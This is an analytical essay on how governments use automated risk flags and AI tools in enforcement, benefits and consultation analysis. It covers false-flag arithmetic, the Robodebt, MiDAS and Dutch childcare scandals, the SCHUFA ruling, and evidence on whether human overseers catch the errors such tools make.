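Suppose a food agency oversees 100,000 firms, and 2% of them are breaking the rules. Its tool catches 90% of the firms in breach and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

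1. There are 2,000 firms in breach. The tool flags 1,800 of them and misses 200.
2. The other 98,000 firms comply. The tool flags 5% of them, which is 4,900.
3. The agency receives 6,700 flags, and 1,800 of those firms are in breach, or about 27%.

Almost three in four flagged firms have therefore done nothing wrong, even though the tool flags only one compliant firm in 20. There are 49 compliant firms for every firm in breach, so the compliant firms it flags outnumber the real offenders.

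The supplier could still truthfully call this tool 95% accurate, because it sorts 94,900 of the 100,000 firms correctly. A tool that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate. A more useful figure for the agency is the share of flags that turn out to be right, which depends on the breach rate *b*:

```
share of flags that are right = 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.05(1 − b))
```

| Firms in breach | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
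|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 0.5% | 450 | 4,975 | 8% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 30% | 27,000 | 3,500 | 89% |

With these error rates, most flags are right only if more than about 5% of firms are in breach. A trial can therefore mislead an agency badly. If the agency tests the tool on firms that inspectors already suspect, 30% of which are in breach, nine flags in ten will be right. If it then runs the same tool on a whole industry where 0.5% of firms are in breach, more than nine flags in ten will be wrong.

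Whether 27% is good enough depends on the use. Inspectors who visited 6,700 firms at random would find about 134 in breach, whereas they would find 1,800 by visiting the 6,700 that the tool flags, so the tool is very useful for planning visits. But if the agency fined every flagged firm €1,000, compliant firms would pay a total of €4.9 million.

### Why agencies want flags

*Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas 2024), a report to ACUS, describes several American tools used to decide where to look for violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, uses one to search company filings for patterns that preceded past misconduct. Another looks for insider trading by comparing traders who made money with traders who lost it. Investigators could not do this by hand, since daily trading on the New York Stock Exchange now runs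 into the billions.

The best figure in the report comes from the Environmental Protection Agency. With the University of Chicago, it built a trial system to select sites for inspection under the main US law on hazardous waste, and detection of violations improved by 47%. If ordinary inspections found violations at 20 of every 100 sites, for example, that improvement would raise the number to about 29. Companies that obey the law also benefit, because better targeting means they are inspected less often.

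In these cases an error usually wastes some of a company's time and does little other harm. An SEC investigator still has to find out who told the trader about the merger, and an environmental inspector still has to find the leaking drum, and takes no further action if there isn't one.

Karanicolas also warns that the tools may miss new kinds of fraud because they learn from past enforcement, and that a contractor or employee who knows which patterns trigger a flag could sell that knowledge to the firms under investigation. If inspectors visit only flagged sites, they will find violations only at those sites, and the next version of the tool will learn from those skewed results. An agency can limit this by choosing some sites to inspect at random. It could also use those inspections to estimate the breach rate and how many offenders the tool misses.

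The three failures below all began with something like a flag. Each agency had a reason to look more closely at somebody's benefits, but took money without checking properly.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was supposed to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to the financial year 2010–11. It began in 2015 as a pilot that the government later expanded, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that Catherine Holmes led from August 2022 and that reported in July 2023. The plan covered more than 850,000 possible overpayments, and the government expected to collect over A$1 billion, as LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reports. In its automated form, the scheme worked like this:

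1. A computer compared a person's yearly income in tax records with the income that the person had reported to the welfare agency every fortnight.
2. If the figures did not match, the agency asked the person to explain the difference.
3. If the person did not reply, or could not provide payslips, the program spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.
4. The agency demanded the difference as a debt. It could then send debt collectors or take the person's tax refund.

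The flag became a sanction in step 3. A woman might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, lose her job, and then claim benefits for 13 fortnights in which she truthfully reports no income. Averaging her earnings over the year assigns A$500 to every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100, the program calculates that the agency overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight. She then gets a bill for A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

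The method had no legal basis. Social security law required the agency to use what a person actually earned in each fortnight, which a yearly total does not show. Officials seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence. Holmes called the method "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, had publicly warned about it in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

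Robodebt also shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had to disprove the debt, often with bank statements and payslips from several years earlier. The department could have demanded these documents from banks and employers itself, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. Someone whose former employer had gone bankrupt might have had no way to prove that she didn't owe the money.

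In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the court found that the government had raised at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

The program needed no AI, since it only matched two databases and did a division. Matching the databases was reasonable, because a mismatch can indicate an overpayment, and asking the employer would have settled many cases. But ministers also had a false picture of the people they were checking. The evidence before the commission showed very little welfare fraud, according to a summary released by Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT. A mismatch was therefore very weak evidence that a recipient had cheated.

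### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency went a step further than Australia's and automatically found people guilty of fraud. From about 2013 it used a system called MiDAS, short for Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* traces the procedure:

1. MiDAS looked for differences between the wages that employers reported and the benefits that people claimed.
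2. When it found one, it sent the person a questionnaire. People with online accounts had ten days to answer, and people who used paper had 14.
3. If the person did not answer in time, the agency's rules required a finding that she had deliberately misled it. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if she also wrote that she had not meant to give false information.
4. MiDAS sent notices that demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount.
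5. If she did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, the state took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

Step 3 turned the flag into a penalty by treating silence as proof of intent. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not determine.

Many people had good reasons for not answering. In *Cahoo v. SAS Inst. Inc*, an earlier opinion in the same case, Lawson (2018) sets out the plaintiffs' allegations that MiDAS searched six years of old claims and posted questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used because their benefits had ended. The plaintiffs also alleged that the questionnaire did not tell people why the system suspected them. According to the allegations, a consultant had advised the agency to redesign the form so that people would not think answering was voluntary, but the new form still did not warn them that failing to answer would count as fraud.

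Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff, did not answer a questionnaire in 2014. A year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. She was not an ideal plaintiff, since she admitted that the notices were in her online account and that she had deleted some of the agency's emails. But an unread message is a reason to send a letter or make a phone call, since it doesn't show whether she lied on her claim.

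Even answering in time did not necessarily stop the agency from collecting. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He appealed on time through its website, but the agency took his tax refund the following June while his case was still unresolved. In September 2015 it reviewed the information he had sent and declared its decisions "null and void". It later returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

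MiDAS identified 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. When the state later reviewed these findings, 20,965 of the first 22,427 cases it checked (93%) were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). A fuller review reversed 85% of 40,195 cases that the computer had decided and nobody had appealed, Michigan Public (2017) reports.

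These figures measure wrong findings of fraud, but a flag can be correct even when the finding of fraud is wrong. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, had reported an incorrect wage but said it was a mistake. In a case like hers, the system could correctly identify a mismatch in the wage records, and even an overpayment, while the penalty was still unjustified.

Staff had taken some part in about 28,000 other cases that the computer had identified. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages, as Robodebt did with yearly income. Human involvement may have reduced the errors, although staff may also have handled different kinds of cases.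 Their involvement was clearly not enough, partly because they could follow the same rules as the computer. An employee who applied the rule to an unanswered questionnaire would also have found fraud.

MiDAS ran on "logic trees", which are fixed chains of if-then rules, not AI in any modern sense. The court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and traced the rules to the agency, which had supplied them to the software company. The rules would pass the influence check for traceability, since a reader could see which one had produced each finding.

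The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped the automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Since then, trained staff have had to investigate every case and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Michigan also passed a law that forbids finding fraud based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). A further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people was approved in January 2024, nine years after some of them had lost their money (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

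### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

AI caused only part of the harm in the Dutch case. The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether the parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model trained on earlier applications to give new ones a risk score, and staff then checked the applications with the highest scores.

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who reviewed a high-risk application received no explanation of its score, so they had to look for a problem without knowing what it was supposed to be.

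Other families came under suspicion without any model. In 2014 an anti-fraud team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of hundreds of parents who used it. The National Ombudsman investigated the treatment of 232 of these families in 2017 and found it disproportionately harsh. Stopping the payments turned the suspicion into a sanction, because nobody had yet established whether each family was entitled to them. Parents sent in documents and often could not find out which ones were missing.

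The tax administration read the law to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs lost the benefit for the whole year, so a small error could be ruinous. If she had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 of her share, she had to repay all €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this reading for years, until October 2019. Officials also denied ordinary repayment plans to parents they labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence.

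A parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020. It found violations of basic principles of the rule of law and blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned in January 2021. The scandal had affected tens of thousands of parents.

The model helped determine who faced a check, and a family could lose its home as a result of one. But deleting the model would not have saved the Eindhoven families or changed the rule on repayments. A biased selection tool does far less damage if the worst result for an honest family is a letter and an hour of paperwork.

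### When a score is already the decision

Agencies often defend a flag by saying that somebody else makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a version of this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks.

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it explained the method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

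The case turned on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's rule on automated decisions. The court applied three conditions:

1. *There must be a decision.* The court read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. *The decision must be based solely on automated processing.* Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically.
3. *The decision must have legal effects or affect the person significantly in a similar way.* The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

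The Court of Justice concluded that a score is itself a decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it and it plays a determining role in granting credit. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain the result to the woman because it did not make the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The same reasoning can apply to a government risk flag. Suppose a city buys fraud scores from a company and stops housing benefit almost every time a score is high. Even if an official signs each letter, the score probably counts as the decision. The city would normally need a law that authorises the scoring and gives people at least the right to have a human intervene, to put their side and to contest the result. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note by a barristers' chambers, mentions local government among the fields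 where automated decisions are now established.

It is less clear whether the ruling applies if the city builds the tool itself. The court worried about a gap in protection because three parties were involved: the person, the scoring company and the bank. If one agency calculates the score and makes the final decision, it should have all the information and can't blame anyone outside. The court's broad definition of a decision could still cover the score.

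The court also did not set a percentage above which an official relies too strongly on a score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, it relied on the German court's description of what banks did in practice. An agency therefore cannot protect itself just by writing "the official decides" in its rules. It also needs records of how often officials depart from the flag, and why.

Only 1,800 of the food agency's 6,700 flagged firms are in breach. If, according to such records, inspectors visited all 6,700 and penalised about 1,800, they probably checked for themselves. If they penalised 6,500, they must have penalised thousands of compliant firms.

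Whether Article 22 applies also depends on the flag's effect. A flag that freezes a café owner's benefits for three months would affect her significantly enough to count, but one that leads only to a short inspection probably would not.

### Russia's planned law on AI in inspections

Russia wants to amend its law on state inspections to cover the use of AI. Alexei Khersontsev, a deputy economy minister, said on 19 November 2026 that he expected parliament to pass the amendments by the end of the year (Интерфакс, *Поправки о применении ИИ в надзорной деятельности должны принять до 2027 года*, 2026). Inspectors already use AI to recognise violations in photographs, video, drone footage and satellite data. The government also wants AI to analyse the large databases it keeps on businesses.

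Khersontsev promised that the inspector would make the final decision, which fits the rule that AI only flags. But he was describing a plan, and whether the rule holds depends on how the amendments define the effect of a flag.

The programme follows a fall in inspections from more than 2 million in 2015 to 262,000 in the first ten months of 2026. Planned inspections now cover only sites in the two highest risk categories. Unplanned ones are triggered by risk indicators, which are signs of a possible breach that the authorities have defined in advance. With so few visits, the system's selection of firms matters much more, and a dangerous firm that it misses may go uninspected for years.

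Khersontsev wants the indicators to come close to 100%, which would be extremely hard in the example of the 100,000 firms. For 99% of flags to be right at a breach rate of 2%, the tool could wrongly flag only about 18 of the 98,000 compliant firms, instead of 4,900. An agency could get closer by flagging only the most obvious cases, but it would then miss more breaches.

RIA Novosti's *Госконтроль смещается к риск-ориентированному подходу, считают в Госдуме* (2026) reports that Dmitry Skrivanov, a member of the State Duma's committee on state control, said modern algorithms can identify a potential problem with up to 80% accuracy. He did not say what the 80% measures. It could mean that 80% of flags are correct, or that the algorithm catches 80% of breaches, which would leave the number of false flags unknown.

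Russia has already given some flags an automatic consequence. From 2022 to 2025 the government restricted inspections to help businesses, but inspectors still had a duty to inspect when a risk indicator was triggered, according to Kommersant's *Контроль держит дистанцию* (2026). This consequence is mild, because an inspection can show whether the flag was right. The duty also stops an inspector from ignoring a flag on a friend's company.

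Officials are now discussing an exemption from planned on-site inspections for companies that install AI monitoring. The absence of a flag would then have a consequence too, because a firm whose cameras flagged nothing would receive no planned visit. A faulty or misdirected camera could protect a firm from inspection, and random visits would be an inexpensive safeguard against this.

Anton Gorelkin, another member of the Duma, proposed in October that citizens should have the right to a review by a human specialist of decisions made with AI (RT's *Депутат Горелкин предложил защитить россиян от решений, принятых ИИ* (2026)). This right would help, but Bauserman's case shows that when the review happens matters as much as who does it.

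### What keeps a flag from becoming a penalty

The most important condition is independent evidence, which comes from neither the flag nor the data behind it. Suppose inspectors visit all 6,700 flagged firms and measure the fridges, correctly identifying 95% of the firms in breach and wrongly accusing 1% of the others. They would penalise 1,710 guilty firms and 49 innocent ones, so 97% of the penalties would be right. If they only rechecked the data that had triggered the flags, they might confirm all 4,900 false flags. Michigan's staff were in roughly this position when they applied the computer's rules to an unanswered questionnaire.

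This also explains why speed cameras are easier to defend than risk scores. A photograph with a measured speed is evidence of what one driver did, while a risk score shows only that a person or firm resembles others that broke the rules.

People also need notice of the accusation and the facts behind it, through a channel that reaches them. Agencies often object that this would teach cheats how to avoid detection. Karanicolas recommends withholding information only if releasing it would clearly harm enforcement and that harm outweighs the public interest. Notice is easier to give when the agency has independent evidence. It can tell the café owner that her fridge was at 12 degrees without revealing why the tool chose her café. If the agency can't state its case without disclosing how the tool works, it probably has no evidence apart from the flag.

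A person who doesn't reply may have moved house, fallen ill or stopped using an account. The agency should try to contact them another way and then decide on the evidence it has. It can refuse a new application if the applicant never provides the necessary documents, but it should not infer fraud from an unopened email.

The hearing has to come before any loss. For the café owner, this could be just a phone call or a written reply that an official has to read. An appeal should suspend collection, since people who live on benefits may lose their homes while they wait for a refund. There are exceptions, such as when an inspector finds rotten meat and has to close a kitchen at once. But he has seen the meat, and the owner can get a hearing within days. A flag alone would rarely justify acting before a hearing.

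An agency that can't afford hearings for every case can pursue fewer cases. If it has 6,700 flags and enough staff for 2,000 cases, it can start with the strongest flags and leave the others alone. Automatic findings can also end up being expensive, as they did in Michigan, where the state had to review about 40,000 of them and refund the people it had wrongly accused.

Finally, a flag should have no automatic consequence except a closer look. This rules out even consequences that nobody calls a penalty, such as a payment put on hold, a licence that cannot be renewed, or a warning that other agencies can see. An agency can test its system by asking what would happen if no official acted on a flag for a month. The flag should still be waiting in a queue, whereas in Michigan the person would have received a fraud finding and a bill.

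## Whether the official who signs is really deciding

A flag in a queue does no harm until somebody acts on it. The person it concerns then depends on the official who opens the file. Her signature shows that she approved the result, but not whether she would have noticed an error.

Suppose a city's AI tool recommends decisions on 1,000 applications for market stalls and gets 100 wrong. If the official approves everything, she signs 100 wrong decisions. If she catches 70 of the errors without changing any correct recommendations, she signs 30. Both cases satisfy the rule that a named human stays responsible, so the rule's value depends on how many errors officials catch.

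### Ben Green's argument

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress the official's freedom to depart from the machine's advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people.

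An agency can get around the first kind of rule by adding a person who clicks "approve". Freedom to disagree does not help much either if people disagree in the wrong cases. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain defendants who would have been released under the tool's recommendations.

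Policies that require officials to be meaningfully involved usually expect them to understand the system and weigh its advice against everything else they know. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. Other studies found that automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to check the system's output.

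His general explanation for these failures is that agencies adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. This explanation applies less to legal texts than to risk scores. A social worker cannot look up whether a child's risk is really 7 out of 20, but a lawyer can open the Food Act and read the section that a draft cites. It is much harder for her to notice something the draft has left out.

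Green also argues that a promise of human oversight makes a poor system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, but let judges use its scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score that is not allowed to change any sentence is useless, and if it is allowed to change one, the judge's discretion does not make it more accurate.

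He would therefore require agencies to justify the system itself in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. The food agency whose flags were wrong almost three times in four would have to show that its inspectors dismiss the false flags, rather than just say that they make the decisions.

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scores each report and staff decide whether to investigate. For a time, a fault made the tool display wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Green cites this study as an exception. The staff could judge the score against the caller's account and the family's records.

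Another answer to Green is to keep human oversight but test whether it works. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine urged the EU to require such tests in its AI Act. Green would require similar evidence, but he would not let an agency use the tool until the agency had that evidence. His article predates the spread of language models, and most of its evidence is about predictions rather than texts.

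### Experiments with officials and other professionals

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people defer to algorithms. Participants chose which of three teachers should not have their contract renewed. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, along with information that conflicted with the predictions. The predictions came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others.

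The first experiment had 605 participants and the second had 904. Neither found that people followed the algorithm more than the expert. The second did find selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, in this case about the teacher's ethnic group. This tendency did not differ significantly by whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert.

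The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and it found no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

These results are reassuring only in that people did not trust a machine's advice more than the same advice from an expert. People who trusted both equally, but too much, would have shown no automation bias in these experiments. An official who accepts whatever a senior colleague or software tells her would show none either, but she would be a poor check on both.

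The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. Some used a system designed to be fair, and others used a generic one that discriminated.

Participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether the system was discriminatory or fair, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. If each case offered two options, people who ignored the advice would still have agreed with it about half the time. The EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the same Centre, accordingly reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

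This is weak evidence of automation bias, because people who ignore all advice also fail to distinguish good advice from bad. It is much stronger evidence that oversight failed, because the overseers did not stop the generic system's discrimination from affecting the results. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but not bias by nationality. Participants tended to endorse suggestions that matched their own leanings, which resembles the selective adherence in the second Dutch experiment. In its later summary, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

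An agency therefore cannot assume either that its staff will follow the tool or that they will resist it. According to earlier research summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, while people who expect to account for their decisions rely on the tool less. A tired official who has 90 files and expects no questions about them may rely on the tool more than she would with 20 files and a hearing on Friday.

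No published experiment appears to have tested how well officials review bills or regulations that a language model has drafted. The closest large body of evidence comes from Britain, where officials have corrected language models' readings of public consultation replies.

### How to check 50,000 replies in 22 hours

Consult, the British government's tool, first proposes a list of themes for each consultation question. Officials can edit the list. A language model then assigns themes to every reply, a step the government calls mapping. In the evaluations, a reviewer saw each reply with the model's themes already ticked, changed any she disagreed with and saved the result.

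The experts who spent 22 hours checking Consult's work on the water policy responses did not read every response. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales, says its staff compared the tool's output with human reviewers' work on a sample. Policy experts separately read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups. Of the 50,114 responses, 48,345 came through four campaigns. One campaign sent 970 copies of a single template, which the Commission considered separately.

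In other evaluations of Consult, the median check took 23 seconds in a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures and 19 seconds in one on disability benefits. At that pace, one person could check between 3,400 and 4,200 answers in 22 hours. The real number would be lower, because long answers take much longer to check than the median.

Nineteen seconds is enough to read a short comment. In the benefits consultation, answers that reviewers finished in under five seconds averaged 14 words, while those that took over a minute averaged 70. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) interprets this as reviewers giving longer answers the time they needed. But reviewers also had to consider whether the model had left out any theme on the list, which is harder to do quickly than confirming the themes it had selected.

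The Scottish reviewers did more than approve the output. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that six experts went through the replies and changed the themes in 40% of them. They used the label "Other", for points that no theme covered, 793 times, while the tool had used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where they added "Other", they also removed the label "No Reason Given", so the tool had missed a reason that a reader could see.

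### What agreement between people and the tool can hide

The evaluations use an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure agreement between the tool and the reviewer. The score combines the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found with the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepted. If the tool finds only "cost" in a letter and the reviewer finds "cost" and "safety", the tool has found half of the reviewer's themes and the reviewer has accepted all of the tool's, so the score is 0.67.

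| Evaluation | Did reviewers see the AI's answer first? | Answers left unchanged | F1, AI and reviewer | F1, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scottish cosmetic procedures | Yes | 60% | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Consult, Water Commission | Yes | 64% to 69% | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 73% | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Transport department's tool, earlier test | No | Does not apply | 0.75 | Not given |
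| Transport department's tool, live use | Yes | Not given | 0.93 | Not given |

According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult's answers on the water responses matched those of one or both groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the two groups matched each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours the tool, because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other. A fairer measure is how often reviewers left the answers unchanged, which was 64% to 69% according to the Incubator's list of evaluations, *Insights*.

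One group kept 64% of the answers, the other kept 69%, and 83% were kept by at least one group, so about 50% were kept by both. The groups agreed with each other on 55%, so they made the same correction to only about 5%. For about 17% of the answers, both groups made a change, but their changes usually differed. Some of this is ordinary disagreement about what a letter means, since a complaint about water bills could count as "cost" or "fairness".

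There is a further problem with the finding that Consult agrees with reviewers better than they agree with each other. Suppose it gets 160 of 400 answers wrong, and two reviewers each notice a random quarter of the errors and correct them in the same way:

1. Each reviewer corrects 40 answers and leaves 360 unchanged, so the tool seems to be right 90% of the time. It is really right 60% of the time.
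2. By chance, both reviewers correct the same 10 answers. Each also corrects 30 that the other missed.
3. The reviewers therefore disagree on 60 answers and agree on 340, or 85%.

The tool agrees with each reviewer more than they agree with each other because both of them missed most of its errors. More generally, if *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *c* is the share of errors that each reviewer catches:

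```
agreement of tool and reviewer   = 1 − ec
agreement of the two reviewers   = 1 − 2ec(1 − c)
```

The first figure is higher whenever reviewers catch fewer than half the errors. Consult's results could also occur if the tool is excellent and the reviewers are careful but differ in which themes they prefer. The evaluations can't show which explanation is right, because every reviewer started from the tool's answer.

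The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that a similar tool scored 0.75 when people had assigned the themes without seeing the AI's work, and 0.93 in live use, where researchers corrected answers the AI had already given. The department acknowledges the risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

Anchoring does not explain the whole difference. The two tests used different consultations, and crowdworkers had helped to label much of the first set. On the three questions that the department's own researchers had labelled, the average score was 0.82, which still leaves a gap of 0.11. That gap comes mainly from how often people rejected the AI's themes. Researchers who worked blind rejected about 18% of the themes that the AI had assigned to those three questions, whereas reviewers in live use rejected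 about 4%. The share of people's themes that the AI had found differed much less, at 89% in the blind test and 93% in live use.

One would expect this pattern if people tend to leave a ticked box ticked. To confirm that they do, the department could give the same replies to two groups of researchers and show only one group the AI's answers.

### How much can safely go unread

The government plans to apply checks like these to less of the work. In an earlier press release, the UK government said that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without reviewing every response, although they would always review the themes. The tool has supported 38 live consultations in ten departments, and the Government Digital Service wants to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing.

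This is reasonable if ministers mainly want to know which arguments were most common. In the benefits consultation, the reviewers' corrections moved each major theme an average of half a place in the ranking. The Transport department likewise treats the check on individual answers as optional and wants staff to spend their time on the list of themes. In its blind test, the tool had found only 75% of the themes that people found.

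To check the list, staff read a random sample of replies. If a share *p* of the replies makes a point, the chance that a sample of *n* replies misses it is roughly (1 − *p*)^*n*. In the earlier example, 40 of 1,000 replies came from food banks that needed an exception to the fridge rule. An official who reads 74 replies has a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. The Transport department's reviewers took an average of 160 minutes to review 100 replies, so 74 would take her about two hours.

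A sample is little use for finding very rare points. If three engineers among 50,000 people warn that a valve will fail, an official would have to read about 31,600 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the warnings. The department's tool therefore searches separately for "golden insights", points that few people make but that could matter for policy. Only the AI has searched the unread replies for these, so the official can reject a poor suggestion but will rarely learn of a point the AI missed.

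### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal rule on human oversight. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. The article explicitly requires that she be able to remain aware of automation bias.

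*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* explains that a separate provision requires agencies using the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, which goes further than the GDPR's idea of meaningful involvement. An agency would break this rule if it gave the job to a trainee who was not allowed to reject a recommendation.

But the Act does not say how many errors an overseer must catch. Being aware of automation bias is also a weak safeguard if, as Green reports, the bias persists after training. A city could formally comply by giving its officials a course, a manual and a stop button, even if those officials approved 99 of the 100 wrong recommendations on market stalls.

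Most of the tools that governments use to write laws fall outside the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes deciding who qualifies for public benefits and helping judges to research and apply the law, but not drafting bills, searching the statute book for gaps or sorting consultation replies. A ministry is not a court, so the entry on judges does not cover a tool that interprets statutes for a ministry's drafters. The food agency's inspection tool would probably fall outside the list too, because the entry on law enforcement concerns crime.

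The Act also exempts a listed system if it does only narrow or preparatory work and does not materially influence the decision, unless it profiles people. A supplier might describe a flag as preparatory, but whether it influences the decision depends on what officials do with it.

The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, so Article 14 does not yet bind a benefits office. Governments that want a standard for law-drafting tools will have to write their own.

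### Measures that could make a review effective

Having people form a preliminary view before they see the AI's answer is the measure with the most direct experimental support. Green calls it promising. In an experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several designs that forced people to think for themselves. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but participants rated the most effective designs worst.

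The experiment did not involve officials or legal texts. Judging every case twice would use up much of the time that AI saves, but an agency could do it for a random sample. If the licensing official decided 50 of her 1,000 applications before seeing the tool's recommendation, the city would learn how often her own judgment differs from the tool's. A drafter could spend ten minutes listing what a food regulation must specify, such as whether it covers market stalls, before opening the model's draft. She would then be more likely to notice anything the draft left out.

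A ministry could test its reviewers by planting errors in the legal texts they check, for example by changing a "must" to a "may" or deleting games of chance from a gambling tax. Airports test baggage screeners the same way, by projecting images of weapons onto the X-rays of harmless bags. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate is that she catches 60%, but with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If the tool makes 50 similar errors a year and she catches 60% of them, she would miss about 20.

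No government appears to have published a trial of planting errors in legal drafts, so the case for doing it rests on logic and on practice in other fields. The planted errors would have to resemble those the tool really makes, and somebody would have to remove every one before the text went to parliament.

Published override rates are easy to collect, and a rate near zero is a good reason to investigate, but the rate alone does not show whether officials improve the results. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 recommendations on market stalls are wrong, and two officials each override 100 recommendations, a rate of 10%. One overrides exactly the 100 that are wrong, and the city makes no errors. The other picks at random and, on average, corrects 10 errors and spoils 90 good results, which leaves 180 wrong decisions instead of the 100 that would result from accepting every recommendation.

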